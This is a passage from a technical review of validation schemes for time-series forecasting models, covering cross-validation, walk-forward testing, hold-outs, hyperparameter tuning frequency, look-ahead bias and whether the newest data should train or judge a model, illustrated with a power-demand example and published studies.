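Schnaubelt's simulations, some of which appeared above in the comparison of layouts, cover eight schemes and eleven processes in all, with the last 20 percent of each 10,000-row series as the truth. The features were the previous five values of the series. The cross-validation and walk-forward schemes all used ten splits, and the walk-forward schemes started with 40 percent of the available data as training rows. For linear regression, these are the mean squared errors of five schemes' estimates, multiplied by 100:

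| What changes over time | Random 10-fold | Blocked 10-fold | Expanding window | Rolling origin, all later data | Last 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.087 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10 percent | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| Coefficients follow a cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.487 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 1.792 | 1.620 | 1.257 | 0.894 | 0.727 |
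| Mean follows a random walk | 2.302 | 0.972 | 0.933 | 1.349 | 0.980 |
| Noise variance falls by 99 percent | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.111 |

Cross-validation is slightly more accurate when nothing changes. After taking square roots, a typical estimate misses the true unexplained share by 0.018 with random k-fold and 0.019 with the expanding window. When the coefficients shrink steadily, random k-fold misses by 0.044 and the rolling origin by 0.029. Wrongly choosing walk-forward therefore adds about 0.001 to the error, while wrongly choosing random k-fold adds about 0.014.

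When conditions are cyclical, cross-validation comes closer to later error than walk-forward validation does. Old conditions return, so the whole record is a better guide to the future than its most recent part, and cross-validation tests on the whole record.

Removing rows around the test blocks made almost no difference in any of these cases. This is not evidence against purging, because the labels were one step ahead and did not overlap, and each test block was 800 rows long. Random k-fold estimates later error especially badly when the mean drifts, but part of that probably comes from the loss measure, which is the unexplained share of the variance in the test rows. Random folds contain rows from every level the mean has taken, which raises that variance and makes the model look better.

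No scheme was consistently best. Schnaubelt ranked the eight schemes from 1 (best) to 8 in every simulation. Over the nine processes with some change, the average ranks for linear regression ran from 4.19 for the rolling origin to 5.19 for random k-fold. A scheme chosen at random would average 4.5. The gap is statistically clear, but chance can easily outweigh it in any single record.

Schnaubelt also varied the strength of the drift and the length of the record. When he shrank the coefficients by less than about 6 percent over the record, cross-validation and walk-forward estimates were similarly accurate. Between 6 and 18 percent, walk-forward schemes were best, and beyond 18 percent, holding out the last 10 percent was best. The 6 percent threshold rose to about 15 percent when the model only had to predict whether the series would go up or down, perhaps because a small change in a coefficient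 rarely reverses the predicted direction.

With the decline fixed at 10 percent, cross-validation, particularly blocked cross-validation, came closest to the later error on series shorter than about 2,000 rows. Walk-forward schemes did better on longer series, and the hold-out did best on the longest. The operator's 1,500 rows fall below the 2,000-row threshold, which would probably be higher for a model that needs more data than a five-coefficient regression.

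### Where the error comes from

Schnaubelt's approximation, introduced above with the learning curves, helps explain these results. Its first term, $\phi_v^2$, is the largest share of variance that any predictor could explain at the test date. He interprets the other two terms, the drift penalty and the estimation error, as a trade-off. Walk-forward schemes reduce the drift penalty by keeping the training and test data closer together, while cross-validation reduces the estimation error by training on more rows.

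With a steady decline, the formula puts most of the difference elsewhere. Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.54 over 10,000 rows, and the analyst has the first 8,000. Ignoring the small correction $c_t$, the formula gives:

| Scheme | Explainable share at the test dates | Outdated training | Estimation error | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-fold | 0.3320 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.332 |
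| Expanding window, 10 splits | 0.3209 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.320 |
| Last 10 percent | 0.3074 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.307 |
| Final model on the next 2,000 rows | 0.2981 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.297 |

Cross-validation is too optimistic by 0.035, the expanding window by 0.023 and the hold-out by 0.010. The two penalties together never reach 0.002. Nearly all the optimism comes from testing on old rows, from a time when the series was easier to predict. In Schnaubelt's simulations of a steady decline, the average optimism was 0.032, 0.018 and 0.008, in the same order. The relative age of the training and test data can matter more when the relation changes faster or reverses.

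The approximation also fits the row in which only the noise variance changes. The coefficient stays the same, so old test points are as easy to predict as new ones, and cross-validation's larger test set gives it an advantage.

Schnaubelt attributes cross-validation's advantage on short records mainly to the formula's $1/n$ term, which is larger for short records. Sampling noise in the test rows is probably another reason, because blocked cross-validation scores every available row, while his expanding window scores only 60 percent of them.

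### Tests on real records

The simulation results might not carry over to real data, where the drift is unknown. Schnaubelt checked this with the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015. He drew 1,000 samples, each with 250 stocks over 1,000 trading days, and trained models to predict whether a stock would beat the day's median return. The models used 31 features, which were the stock's past returns over periods of 1 to 240 days. The schemes again used the first 80 percent of each sample.

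Of the eight schemes, random k-fold gave the least accurate estimates of later error for all three model types, and the rolling origin gave the most accurate. For random forests, the estimated error rate was typically off by 1.04 percentage points with random k-fold, 0.68 with blocked k-fold and 0.53 with the rolling origin. Models for this kind of task are typically right about 54 percent of the time, so an error of one point is a quarter of their advantage over guessing. Every scheme, including the walk-forward ones, underestimated later error on average.

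*Evaluating time series forecasting models* tested a wider range of data, with 62 real series, including water use, solar radiation, stock prices and river flows, and three kinds of simulated stationary series. It used eleven schemes to estimate a model's one-step-ahead loss from the first 70 percent of each series, then compared the estimates with the model's loss on the last 30 percent. A statistical test classed 31 of the real series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. Random k-fold had the best average rank on the stationary series but was among the worst on the non-stationary ones, where the two hold-out schemes were the best.

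One of these, a repeated hold-out, had the best average rank over all 62 series. On the operator's record, it would draw a random cut-off between day 900 and day 1,350, train on the 900 days before it, test on the 150 days after it, and repeat this ten times. It keeps time order and trains on the same amount of data each time, but its test blocks can overlap, unlike those of an ordinary walk-forward test.

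The study's ordinary walk-forward tests estimated later error less accurately than the repeated hold-out on real data, which seems to conflict with Schnaubelt's results. A likely reason is that the study trained the first model on only one of ten blocks of data, while Schnaubelt began with 40 percent of the data. On the operator's record, even without drift, walk-forward validation with a first training set of 150 days would give the flexible model an average loss of 0.163 over nine splits. The repeated hold-out would give 0.133, which is closer to the final model's loss of 0.120.

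The direction of the error also varies between studies. On the 62 series, cross-validation tended to understate the loss and walk-forward schemes tended to overstate it. An earlier study of Twitter posts, by some of the same authors, found the same. But the walk-forward estimates were too optimistic on the S&P 500 data. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, the time-ordered scheme also understated the loss more often than several schemes that hold out whole series, even though its estimates were the closest to the actual loss.

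Two opposing biases can explain this. Short training sets raise the walk-forward error estimate, while a future that is harder to predict than the past makes it too low. Either bias can be larger, so it is safe to call walk-forward tests conservative only when drift is weak.

In earlier work, *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical problem with using cross-validation on time series and recommended the blocked form. However, their series were stationary, and they compared cross-validation with a single hold-out at the end of the record. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* points out that this comparison favours cross-validation, which averages several estimates while the hold-out gives only one. The paper also repeats later simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues. The single hold-out did poorly in them, but the repeated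 hold-out did better than cross-validation on one of the three processes.

### Two comparisons that measure something else

A common worry in finance is that an analyst who tries many strategies will pick one that did well by luck. *Backtest overfitting in the machine learning era* (Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, 2024) compared how well the usual validation schemes guard against this in a synthetic market. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), it found that combinatorial purged cross-validation reduced the risk of overfitting more than the other schemes did, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic trading simulations. This is compatible with Schnaubelt's results. Testing on more of the record makes it less likely that a lucky strategy is chosen, but it can still misjudge the chosen strategy's later returns if the market has changed.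 Results from a synthetic market also can't establish how much real markets drift.

Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, used logs from Microsoft to compare three schemes for validating predictions of how a version of an AI spreadsheet agent would score on a full benchmark, based on its results on a few tasks. In their main setting, with ten tasks, nested k-fold (which repeats task selection inside each training set) always gave the highest $R^2$, followed by the expanding window and then the rolling window. The differences could be very large with noisier data. When they kept every version with at least 5 percent of its results recorded and chose tasks for predictive accuracy alone, $R^2$ was 0.05 for nested k-fold, −0.25 for the expanding window and −1.24 for the rolling window. A negative $R^2$ means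 the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

The paper attributes the gap between k-fold and the expanding window to leakage from the future, and the gap between the two windows to discarding old data. But an expanding window also trains on fewer rows than k-fold, and the study had only 67 versions of the agent, some of which shared a design. Training size could therefore account for much of the first gap. The second gap is also unstable. With a rule that also favoured varied tasks, the expanding window scored −0.32 and the rolling window −0.28. The study had no later period to check the estimates against, so it shows that the schemes disagree but not which one was closer.

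### Which scheme suits which record

The results mostly agree once the kind of change, the length of the record and the size of the first training set are taken into account:

| Record | Likely best estimate of later loss |
|---|---|
| No drift, and either independent rows or an autoregression with uncorrelated errors | Random k-fold |
| Overlapping labels or correlated errors, with little drift, or with changes that regularly come back | Blocked k-fold with purging |
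| Short record with moderate drift | Blocked k-fold with purging, or a walk-forward test with a large first window |
| Long record with moderate, lasting drift | Walk-forward test or repeated hold-out |
| Long record with strong, lasting drift | Hold-out of the newest data |

The thresholds of 2,000 rows and of 6 and 18 percent are rough guides, because they come from simulated autoregressions and nobody can measure the drift in a real record precisely enough to pick the right row of the table. Still, on a long record, a walk-forward test loses little accuracy when there is no drift, whereas random k-fold can be badly wrong when there is.

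For the operator, overlapping labels rule out random k-fold. The seasons favour blocked k-fold, and households switching to heat pumps favour a walk-forward test. With 1,500 rows, running both takes little compute. The fair comparison is on days 901 to 1,500, which both schemes test in full. On those days, the smaller training sets in the walk-forward test would by themselves raise the flexible model's loss by about 0.002. If the gap is about that size, drift has probably done little harm, and the k-fold estimate is more precise. If the walk-forward loss is higher by 0.02, the k-fold models are using information from later days that no live model could have, and the operator should report the walk-forward figure.

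## Tuning hyperparameters once, or again at every split

The tests so far scored a model whose configuration was fixed in advance. Usually the operator has many candidate configurations and must decide when to choose among them and on which data. For example, a boosted ensemble adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. Five learning rates (how far each new tree moves the prediction), four tree depths and two minimum leaf sizes give 40 configurations.

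To compare configurations without touching a test block, the operator runs a smaller walk-forward test inside the training data. The first test block starts on day 751, which leaves room for three inner validation blocks on days 301 to 450, 451 to 600 and 601 to 750. For each block, the operator fits every configuration to the days before it, again following the label rule. The models for the first inner block therefore train on days 1 to 291, and the operator can score the last inner block only through day 741, because later labels are still unknown when the test begins. The three blocks span almost fifteen months, so they cover every season. With only the last block, the operator would tune on late August to mid-January and then test on late January to mid-June.

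### Four procedures and what they cost

1. *Tune once and freeze.* The operator scores all 40 configurations on the inner blocks before day 751 and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Every later split uses it. The model still gets new training rows at each split, but its settings never change.
2. *Tune at every split*, or nested tuning. At each forecast origin the operator repeats the whole search on the three blocks just before it, refits the winner on all usable rows, and scores it on the test block. The winner can differ between splits.
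3. *Tune once and refresh.* The operator searches at the first split, reuses the result, and searches again on a slower schedule, for instance at the fourth split.
4. *Tune on the test blocks.* The operator runs all 40 configurations through all five splits, picks the one with the best average, and reports that average as the expected loss.

| Procedure | Fits to choose | Further fits to test | Total |
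|---|---|---|---|
| Tune once and freeze | 40 × 3 = 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Tune at every split | 5 × 120 = 600 | 5 | 605 |
| Tune at the first and fourth splits | 2 × 120 = 240 | 5 | 245 |
| Tune on the test blocks | 40 × 5 = 200 | 0 | 200 |

At ten minutes a fit, tuning once takes 21 hours and tuning at every split takes just over four days. Another search for the live model on day 1,500 would add 121 fits.

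The choice among the first three should depend on the plan for live use. An operator who will search again before every release should test with nested tuning, because testing a frozen configuration would measure a different procedure. The fourth takes less compute than nested tuning and uses more data per choice, but its average is not a test result.

### How the best average lets later data into earlier splits

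Take two of the 40 configurations, one with deep trees and one with shallow trees. Suppose that households change their heating around day 1,200, and that the deep trees have learned the old relation in more detail. The losses, in MW, might be:

| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep trees | 25 | 25 | 26 | 34 | 36 | 29.2 |
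| Shallow trees | 26 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 26.4 |
| Chosen before each block | 25 | 25 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 27.4 |

Suppose also that the deep trees were 1 MW better on the inner blocks before day 751. An operator who always picks the model that did better on the latest three blocks then uses deep trees for the first four test blocks. Before the fifth, the deep trees' trailing average error has risen to 28.3 MW, against 26.3 MW for the shallow trees, so the operator switches to shallow trees. The last row shows the result.

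The fourth procedure selects shallow trees and reports an error of 26.4 MW, which is 1 MW too low. The whole difference comes from block 4, where shallow trees had an error of 27 MW and the configuration the operator would have been using had an error of 34 MW. Nothing in the record on day 1,200 favoured shallow trees. The procedure chose them using the results of blocks 4 and 5, then counted their error on block 4 as if they had been chosen beforehand.

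Chen and colleagues, whose inflation forecasts appeared above, describe this as common practice in the forecasting literature and call it look-ahead bias. It is easy to miss because every fit follows time order, and the leak happens only in the last step, when someone compares averages. Drift makes the bias worse, but it occurs even without drift because the best of 40 averages is partly due to luck.

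The operator can still use all five blocks to choose the live configuration, since all of those results are available by day 1,510 and ignoring them would waste information. But the reported loss has to come from somewhere else, such as the last row of the table.

### Studies that freeze

Ye and Wanjiku tuned their volatility models once. They trained on 2009 to 2015, compared configurations on 2016, and then used the best ones unchanged for eight test years, 2018 to 2025. For six of the seven architectures, the search covered five network widths and three dropout rates (the share of units that training switches off at random), with three random seeds each, for a total of 270 training runs. Repeating the search for every test year would have taken 2,160 runs, on top of the 560 in the main experiment.

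The tuning period had the same shape as each later fold, with seven years of training data and one of validation, so the frozen settings were always used with the same sample size. Ye and Wanjiku did not freeze the number of passes through the training data. They reset it in every fold by early stopping, which halts training when the validation loss stops improving. The weakness is that they chose the widths and dropout rates for all later folds using a single validation year, which was nine years old by the last test year.

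Lausser, Vuolo and Zagst (2026), in *Data-Driven Duration Management*, kept their hyperparameters fixed for even longer. They forecast government bond yields four weeks ahead, tuned on data from January 2005 to December 2014, and tested on data from December 2014 to February 2025 without changing the settings. They still retrained the networks from scratch every two years and updated the weights every week with one pass over the new data. The validation runs followed the same schedule, which is good practice because a learning rate that suits a full retraining may not suit small weekly updates.

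A configuration that has to last ten years should perform consistently from year to year. To make the final choice, Lausser and colleagues split the validation data into five consecutive folds and added a penalty to the average error, equal to 0.02 times the sum of each fold's 95th percentile of squared errors. This favors networks with fewer large errors. They chose the validation period partly because its mix of rising, falling and calm markets resembles that of the test period, which is a less convincing reason because nobody could have known that in 2014.

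### Studies that re-tune

Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, used both approaches for 29 large U.S. stocks. They re-tuned penalised linear regressions and boosted trees every day, but fitted neural networks once and used them unchanged for all 847 test days, because daily refits would have exceeded their computing budget.

In the main design, with only past volatility as input, the networks had squared errors about 5 percent below those of the standard linear benchmark, and the penalised regressions roughly matched it. This doesn't show that daily tuning is useless, because the model types differ and the researchers did not add the validation rows back to the tuned models' training set. Each day's regression was therefore trained on no data from the previous 424 trading days, while the benchmark used them all. Nested tuning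 should normally end with a refit on the full history, as in the operator's procedure.

Frequent tuning is easier when the tuned part is small. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) adjusts the prediction intervals of an existing forecasting model without changing the model. The refresh interval is adjustable, and the study sets it to one day. Each day, a grid search picks hyperparameters and input features again, judging them on the newer part of some held-out data.

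At the other extreme, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tuned four kinds of model separately for each of 461 batches of malware samples, which took at least 1,844 searches. It compared a static model, scheduled retraining and retraining triggered by a drift detector. All three were tuned in the same way, so a difference between them should come from the retraining rule. Other comparisons need equal tuning too, because a new model tuned at every split will look better than a baseline left at its default settings, whatever the merits of either.

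### Storing each candidate's forecasts

Most of the 605 fits in nested tuning are repeats. At the second split the operator would again fit all 40 configurations to the data before day 451 and score them on days 451 to 600, exactly as at the first. Chen and colleagues avoid this by running every candidate through the record once and storing what it predicted. For each forecast horizon their method goes as follows:

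1. Each month, fit all 49 candidates (seven learning rates times seven numbers of trees) to the latest 120 months of known outcomes, and store the forecast of each.
2. When the inflation figure for a forecast month comes out, store each candidate's absolute error.
3. Average each candidate's errors over the 48 most recent months with known outcomes, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.
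4. Issue the forecast that this candidate has already made.

The store cuts the fits needed each month from 2,352 (48 validation fits for each of 49 candidates) to 49. The selected candidate is the same either way, and the selection uses only errors that a forecaster would already have seen. The choice of grid mattered little, since coarser and shifted grids gave mean absolute errors within about 1 percent of the original.

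The operator's version fits all 40 configurations at seven origins, days 300, 450, 600, 750, 900, 1,050 and 1,200, which takes 280 fits. These supply all the validation scores for the five splits. They also supply the test forecasts for the first four splits, because the model that forecasts days 751 to 900 in the test, for example, is later reused for validation. The fifth test block needs one more fit, of the winning configuration, which brings the total to 281 instead of 605.

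The stored errors are always somewhat old. For a forecast 24 months ahead, the newest error that Chen and colleagues can use comes from a forecast issued two years earlier, so a change affects the choice of candidate at least two years late. Re-tuning every month does not remove this delay.

The method also needs a fixed list of candidates, but many tuning tools search adaptively. The malware study used one that proposes each new configuration based on earlier scores, and Lausser and colleagues used one that also drops weak configurations after a short trial. Such a search tries different candidates at different origins, so few stored errors can be reused. A complete table of stored errors also makes it easy to run the fourth procedure by mistake, because averaging each candidate's errors over all the test blocks takes almost no computing.

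### Why frozen settings age without drift

With an expanding window, the operator's training set doubles from 750 rows at the first split to 1,500 for the live model. For some hyperparameters, the same value has a different effect at the two sizes.

Penalties are the clearest case. Christensen and colleagues write the objective of a penalised regression as the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty. With one standardised feature, ridge regression minimises

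$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t - \beta x_t)^2 + \lambda\beta^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\beta = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\hat\beta_{\text{LS}},$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{LS}}$ is the ordinary least-squares estimate. The sum grows with every row while the penalty stays put. With $\lambda = 250$, the penalty shrinks the coefficient by 25 percent at 750 rows and by 14 percent at 1,500.

For ridge regression this weakening is desirable. If the rows are independent with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\beta^2$ at every sample size, because a longer record needs less shrinkage and a fixed $\lambda$ shrinks the estimate less as the record grows.

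The lasso replaces $\lambda\beta^2$ with $\lambda|\beta|$, which sets a coefficient to exactly zero whenever $|\sum x_t y_t|$ is below $\lambda/2$. For a useless feature, that sum is noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the operator tunes $\lambda$ at 750 rows so that the threshold is two standard deviations, a useless feature gets into the model 4.6 percent of the time. At 1,500 rows, the same $\lambda$ puts the threshold at 1.41 standard deviations, and the rate rises to 15.7 percent. Keeping the rate at 4.6 percent would require a $\lambda$ 41 percent larger.

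Software that averages the squared errors instead of summing them has the opposite problem. The threshold then grows in proportion to $n$, so the frozen penalty gets stricter relative to the noise, and a real feature with a coefficient below $\lambda/2$ stays out of the model however long the record becomes. In scikit-learn, ridge regression sums the squared errors and the lasso averages them, so the effect of the same frozen value can change differently as the record grows, even within one library.

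Tree settings depend on sample size too. A minimum leaf of 20 rows allows at most 37 leaves with 750 rows and 75 with 1,500. A tree of depth six has up to 64 leaves, which leaves about 12 rows in each with 750 rows and 23 with 1,500, so a depth that overfitted early in the record may be fine later. Early stopping usually selects more trees when the training set is longer. If the operator fixes the number of trees that worked with 300 to 600 rows, the live model will probably have too few. For neural networks, the number of weight updates per epoch also changes. With batches of 32, one pass through 750 rows makes 24 updates and one pass through 1,500 rows makes 47.

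A rolling window of fixed length avoids most of this, which is one reason freezing suited Ye and Wanjiku's design. With an expanding window, the operator can freeze rules for setting hyperparameters instead of their values, such as a leaf size of 2 percent of the rows, a lasso penalty that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, or early stopping redone at every fit. Early stopping needs held-out rows, however, so the newest data can be used either to decide when to stop or to train the model, but not both.

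Nested tuning reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the inner models always train on less data than the final model. The earlier learning curves were $0.10 + 30/n$ for the flexible model and $0.115 + 10/n$ for the simple one. When the operator chooses the live configuration, the inner models train on 1,050, 1,200 and 1,350 days. Across these three sizes, the flexible model's average loss is 0.1253 and the simple model's is 0.1234, so the search picks the simple model, although the flexible one would be better at 1,500 days. Picking the simple model raises the loss by 0.0017, or 1.4 percent.

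### How often tuning finds the best configuration

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, the study of 3,111 series cited above in the discussion of gaps, found that most wrong picks add less error than that on records as long as the operator's. Its 50 candidates were different settings of eleven learning algorithms, including random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. Each validation scheme tuned only once, choosing one candidate using the first 70 percent of a series and keeping that choice fixed for the last 30 percent. The study then compared the chosen candidate's error on the last 30 percent with the error of the candidate that turned out best.

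| Validation scheme | Found the best candidate | Extra error, all series | Series under 1,000 rows | Longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding walk-forward | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Blocked 10-fold | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Random 10-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Rolling walk-forward | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Single hold-out | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

The extra errors are medians over the series. A random pick would find the best of the 50 candidates 2 percent of the time, so every scheme beat chance, though each was wrong at least nine times in ten. A wrong pick usually added very little error. For a model with an error of 25 MW, an increase of 0.28 percent is 0.07 MW. Most of the candidates must have been close to the best one, which would explain why the schemes rarely identified it and why missing it usually mattered little. Some series were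 exceptions, with far larger extra errors under every scheme.

Series length made more difference than the choice of scheme. The 371 short series had about five times the extra error of the long ones. On short series, dropping the earliest walk-forward splits, where the training sets are tiny, helped only when the researchers averaged each candidate's rank across splits instead of its error (1.30 percent against 1.44). With average errors, dropping them made no difference.

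Single hold-out is the only scheme that clearly does worse than the others, so the operator should tune on more than one block. In the example from the section on training history, a 25-row window beat the better 100-row window about one time in four on a single 150-day validation block. If the errors on different blocks are independent, using three blocks cuts this to about one time in ten.

### The case for freezing, and how stable the choices are

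If most candidates are nearly tied, a new search at every split mainly creates more chances for noise to change the configuration. Tuning once and freezing the configuration leaves one noisy choice instead of five and keeps the splits comparable. When the operator plots loss against training size, as suggested earlier, a rise in block 4 should then come from the data, whereas with nested tuning it could also come from a new tree depth. The operator can also write down the frozen configuration before the test begins, so readers can check that it did not change.

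Nested tuning at least shows how unstable the selected hyperparameters are. In *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity*, Souza (2026) tuned a trading rule for two currency pairs on one-minute prices from 2022 to 2025. At each step, Souza selected the configuration with the highest time-adjusted profit on a validation block, froze it for the next block of the same length, and searched again. The paper plots how often each value of every hyperparameter was selected for each pair.

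In a histogram of the values chosen across splits, a tall bar at one value means freezing the hyperparameter there would do little harm to performance. Bars of similar height across the grid suggest the validation scores provide little basis for choosing among the values. A pile-up at the edge of the grid means the search range is too narrow, which is worth checking even without a plot. Christensen and colleagues report that their best penalty was almost always inside the range, and that it fell at the lower limit in only about 2.5 percent of cases with their larger set of inputs.

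Souza's search shows how re-tuning can go wrong. The grid includes the length of the training window, from 720 to 12,000 minutes, and the validation block is a half to a sixth of that length. Candidates with different windows are therefore scored on different stretches of the market, one perhaps on the last two hours and another on the last four days. Comparing two candidates cancels the noise they share only if both are scored on the same rows. Souza accepts that some overfitting to local conditions is unavoidable and uses the validation score only to rank candidates.

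A histogram also loses the order of the choices. If one value is chosen in half of the splits and another in the rest, the choice may have alternated, which looks like noise, or switched once, which looks like drift. With five splits, the operator can list the chosen values by date instead. Neighbouring splits tend to agree even if the best setting is not stable, because their searches share two of three validation blocks. The first and fourth splits share none, so agreement between them is better evidence that a setting is stable.

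Chen and colleagues tried a compromise for the learning rate $\eta$ of the algorithm that combines their forecasts. Their grid has 21 values from 0.25 to 1.25. Each month they compare the current value with its two neighbours, pick the one with the lowest error over the latest 60 months, and keep the current value if there is a tie. This lets $\eta$ follow a slow change but prevents it from jumping across the grid after one odd quarter. They use this version as a robustness check and keep $\eta$ fixed at 0.5 for their main results.

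Few studies seem to compare frozen and re-tuned settings on the same test blocks. The nearest evidence is about how often to refit the model. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval for point forecasts was three to four weeks on one retail dataset and eight to ten weeks on another. For probabilistic forecasts, the best intervals were shorter, at about two and four weeks. How often to re-tune is a separate question, and the answer probably depends on the data at least as much.

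The operator can compare frozen and nested tuning with at most one more fit, for a total of 282, because the stored forecasts already contain the first split's winner on the first four test blocks. Both runs then cover the same 750 days. If nested tuning is ahead by a fraction of a percent, as the typical loss from a wrong pick suggests, the operator loses little by freezing. If it is well ahead and the gap widens from block to block, the frozen setting has become less suitable over time. Retuning the first split's choice with rules that scale with the number of rows would then show whether the cause is sample size or drift.

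## Whether the newest data should train the model or judge it

When conditions change gradually, the newest block of labelled data resembles the coming period more than any older block does. This makes it the best data for both training and comparing candidates, but one model cannot use the same rows for both. If the grid operator trains on the newest 150 rows, the model's loss on them will be too low to be a reliable estimate of its loss in the coming period, but if the operator holds them out, the model learns only from older rows.

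Nested tuning is a compromise that chooses settings on the newest blocks and then refits the model with those settings on all the data. How well it works depends on how much the newest rows improve training and how much they improve selection.

### What the newest rows add to training

Much of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a separate case, such as a loan or a delivery. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial datasets of this kind and split each by time into training, validation and test rows, which was unusual. Among 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks, they found 53 that could contain drift and only 15 with the timestamps needed to split by time.

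They also compared four methods on three time-ordered splits and three shuffled splits of the same size, and the methods ranked differently on the two kinds of split. On six of the eight datasets, boosted trees had a smaller lead over neural networks when the test rows came later than the training rows. They suggest that the trees may benefit from leakage between neighbouring dates in shuffled data.

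That experiment changed the test rows. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test periods and rearranged only the rows before them. They used three neural networks and kept the number of training and validation rows the same in each arrangement. The gains below are percentage improvements in each dataset's own score, averaged over the datasets and networks:

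| Rows before the test period, oldest first | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Train, validate, unused | baseline |
| Train, unused, validate | 0.59% |
| Unused, train, validate | 2.21% |
| Validate, train, unused | 1.30% |

The first two arrangements train on the same rows. In the first, the validation block comes right after the training data and the test comes much later, so validation is easier than the test and can favour the wrong settings. Cai and Ye call this *validation bias*. Moving the validation block next to the test period reduces the bias, which accounts for the 0.59 percent.

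The third arrangement leaves the validation block in place and moves the training rows closer to the test. This shortens the *training lag*, the distance between the training data and the test, and adds another 1.62 points. The network that predicts from the most similar training rows gained the most, 2.19 points, which makes sense because it relies directly on having relevant rows.

Nearly all of the 1.62 points come from two datasets. Shortening the lag cut the error on Russian house prices by about 10 percent, averaged over the three networks, and improved the score on shopping offers by about 3 percent. On the other six datasets the average gain was about 0.03 percent, and on the weather data all three networks got slightly worse.

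### Validating on the oldest rows

The fourth arrangement validates on rows from before the training period. It did 0.91 points worse than the third, but that loss is smaller than the gain from shortening the lag. Cai and Ye therefore propose training right up to the test period and validating on old rows that are about as far from the training data as the test rows are. This assumes that the data change by about the same amount over equal stretches of time, in either direction. In support, they measured the distance between the distributions on different dates and found that it depended mostly on how far apart the dates were. The assumption held less well on house prices and shopping offers, the two datasets with the most uneven sampling over time.

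Across eleven methods, this split improved on TabReD's original split by 2.18 percent on average, and a random split of the same rows improved on the original by 2.17 percent. The random split mixes its validation rows among the training rows, so its validation bias is large. Its gain probably comes from training the model on some of the newest rows.

The two differed more in their spread across runs. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17 percent with the proposed split and by 154 percent with the random one. The increase with the random split was largest for boosted trees, at 616 percent for one popular version, partly because their results vary little between seeds. The comparison is uneven because Cai and Ye pooled 45 results for the random split, from three different splits with 15 random seeds each, so its standard deviation also includes variation from how the rows were divided.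 An analyst who draws a single random split does face that extra variation, but it doesn't show that each fitted model is less stable.

A random validation set may also do more harm on larger datasets. TabReD's datasets, as Cai and Ye used them, have 28,000 to 424,000 rows. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the training set from 10,000 to about ten million rows and tuned each model twice, once on validation rows that resembled the later test period and once on random rows from the training period. With small training sets, the choice of validation rows made little difference. From around a million rows, tuning on random rows could make the loss on later data rise as the training set grew, even while the loss on data from the training period kept falling. The effect was strongest for neural networks and milder for boosted trees.

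Their sweep of 95,700 networks suggests a reason. On random rows from the training period, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with more data. On later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters were close to the best on most datasets. Validation on random rows therefore selects networks that are larger than is useful on later data.

The operator has too few rows for that problem, but validating on the oldest rows has another drawback. Suppose the operator validates on days 1 to 150 and trains on the rest. If households switched to heat pumps around day 1,200, none of the validation rows would show the new relation between temperature and demand, and the score would favour settings that suit the old one. The 150 days also cover only January to May. This split is safest when change is steady and the validation rows are needed only to prevent overfitting.

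### Refitting on all the data

The usual way to get both benefits is to hold out the newest rows while choosing the settings, then refit the model on all the data with those settings. Every model in the comparison above had some rows held out for validation, so the 1.62 points partly measure what a model loses without this refit.

In the demand problem, the operator can estimate how much skipping the refit would reduce accuracy. The last walk-forward split trains on rows up to day 1,341. If that model goes live without a refit, its first prediction, on day 1,501, comes 160 days after its last training row, compared with 10 days after a refit. For the random-walk level from the section on training history, with a 100-row window, the extra 150 days raise the squared error in the level from 0.023 to 0.068 and the typical miss from 4.5 to 7.8 MW. Without drift, the refit would matter much less,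 because going from 1,341 to 1,490 rows lowers the loss on the flexible model's learning curve only from 0.122 to 0.120.

A refit's weakness is that the resulting model is untested. Its loss on the newest rows is not a valid test because the model trained on them. If a faulty meter corrupted the last month of data, the model would learn from the fault and no validation score would reveal it.

One alternative is to deploy a model that has already been scored. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) compares a refit on all the data with LASTFOLD, a strategy that trains the final model only on the last fold's training rows. In a walk-forward test this is the last model scored, so its loss on the newest block is known, but it has the lag just calculated.

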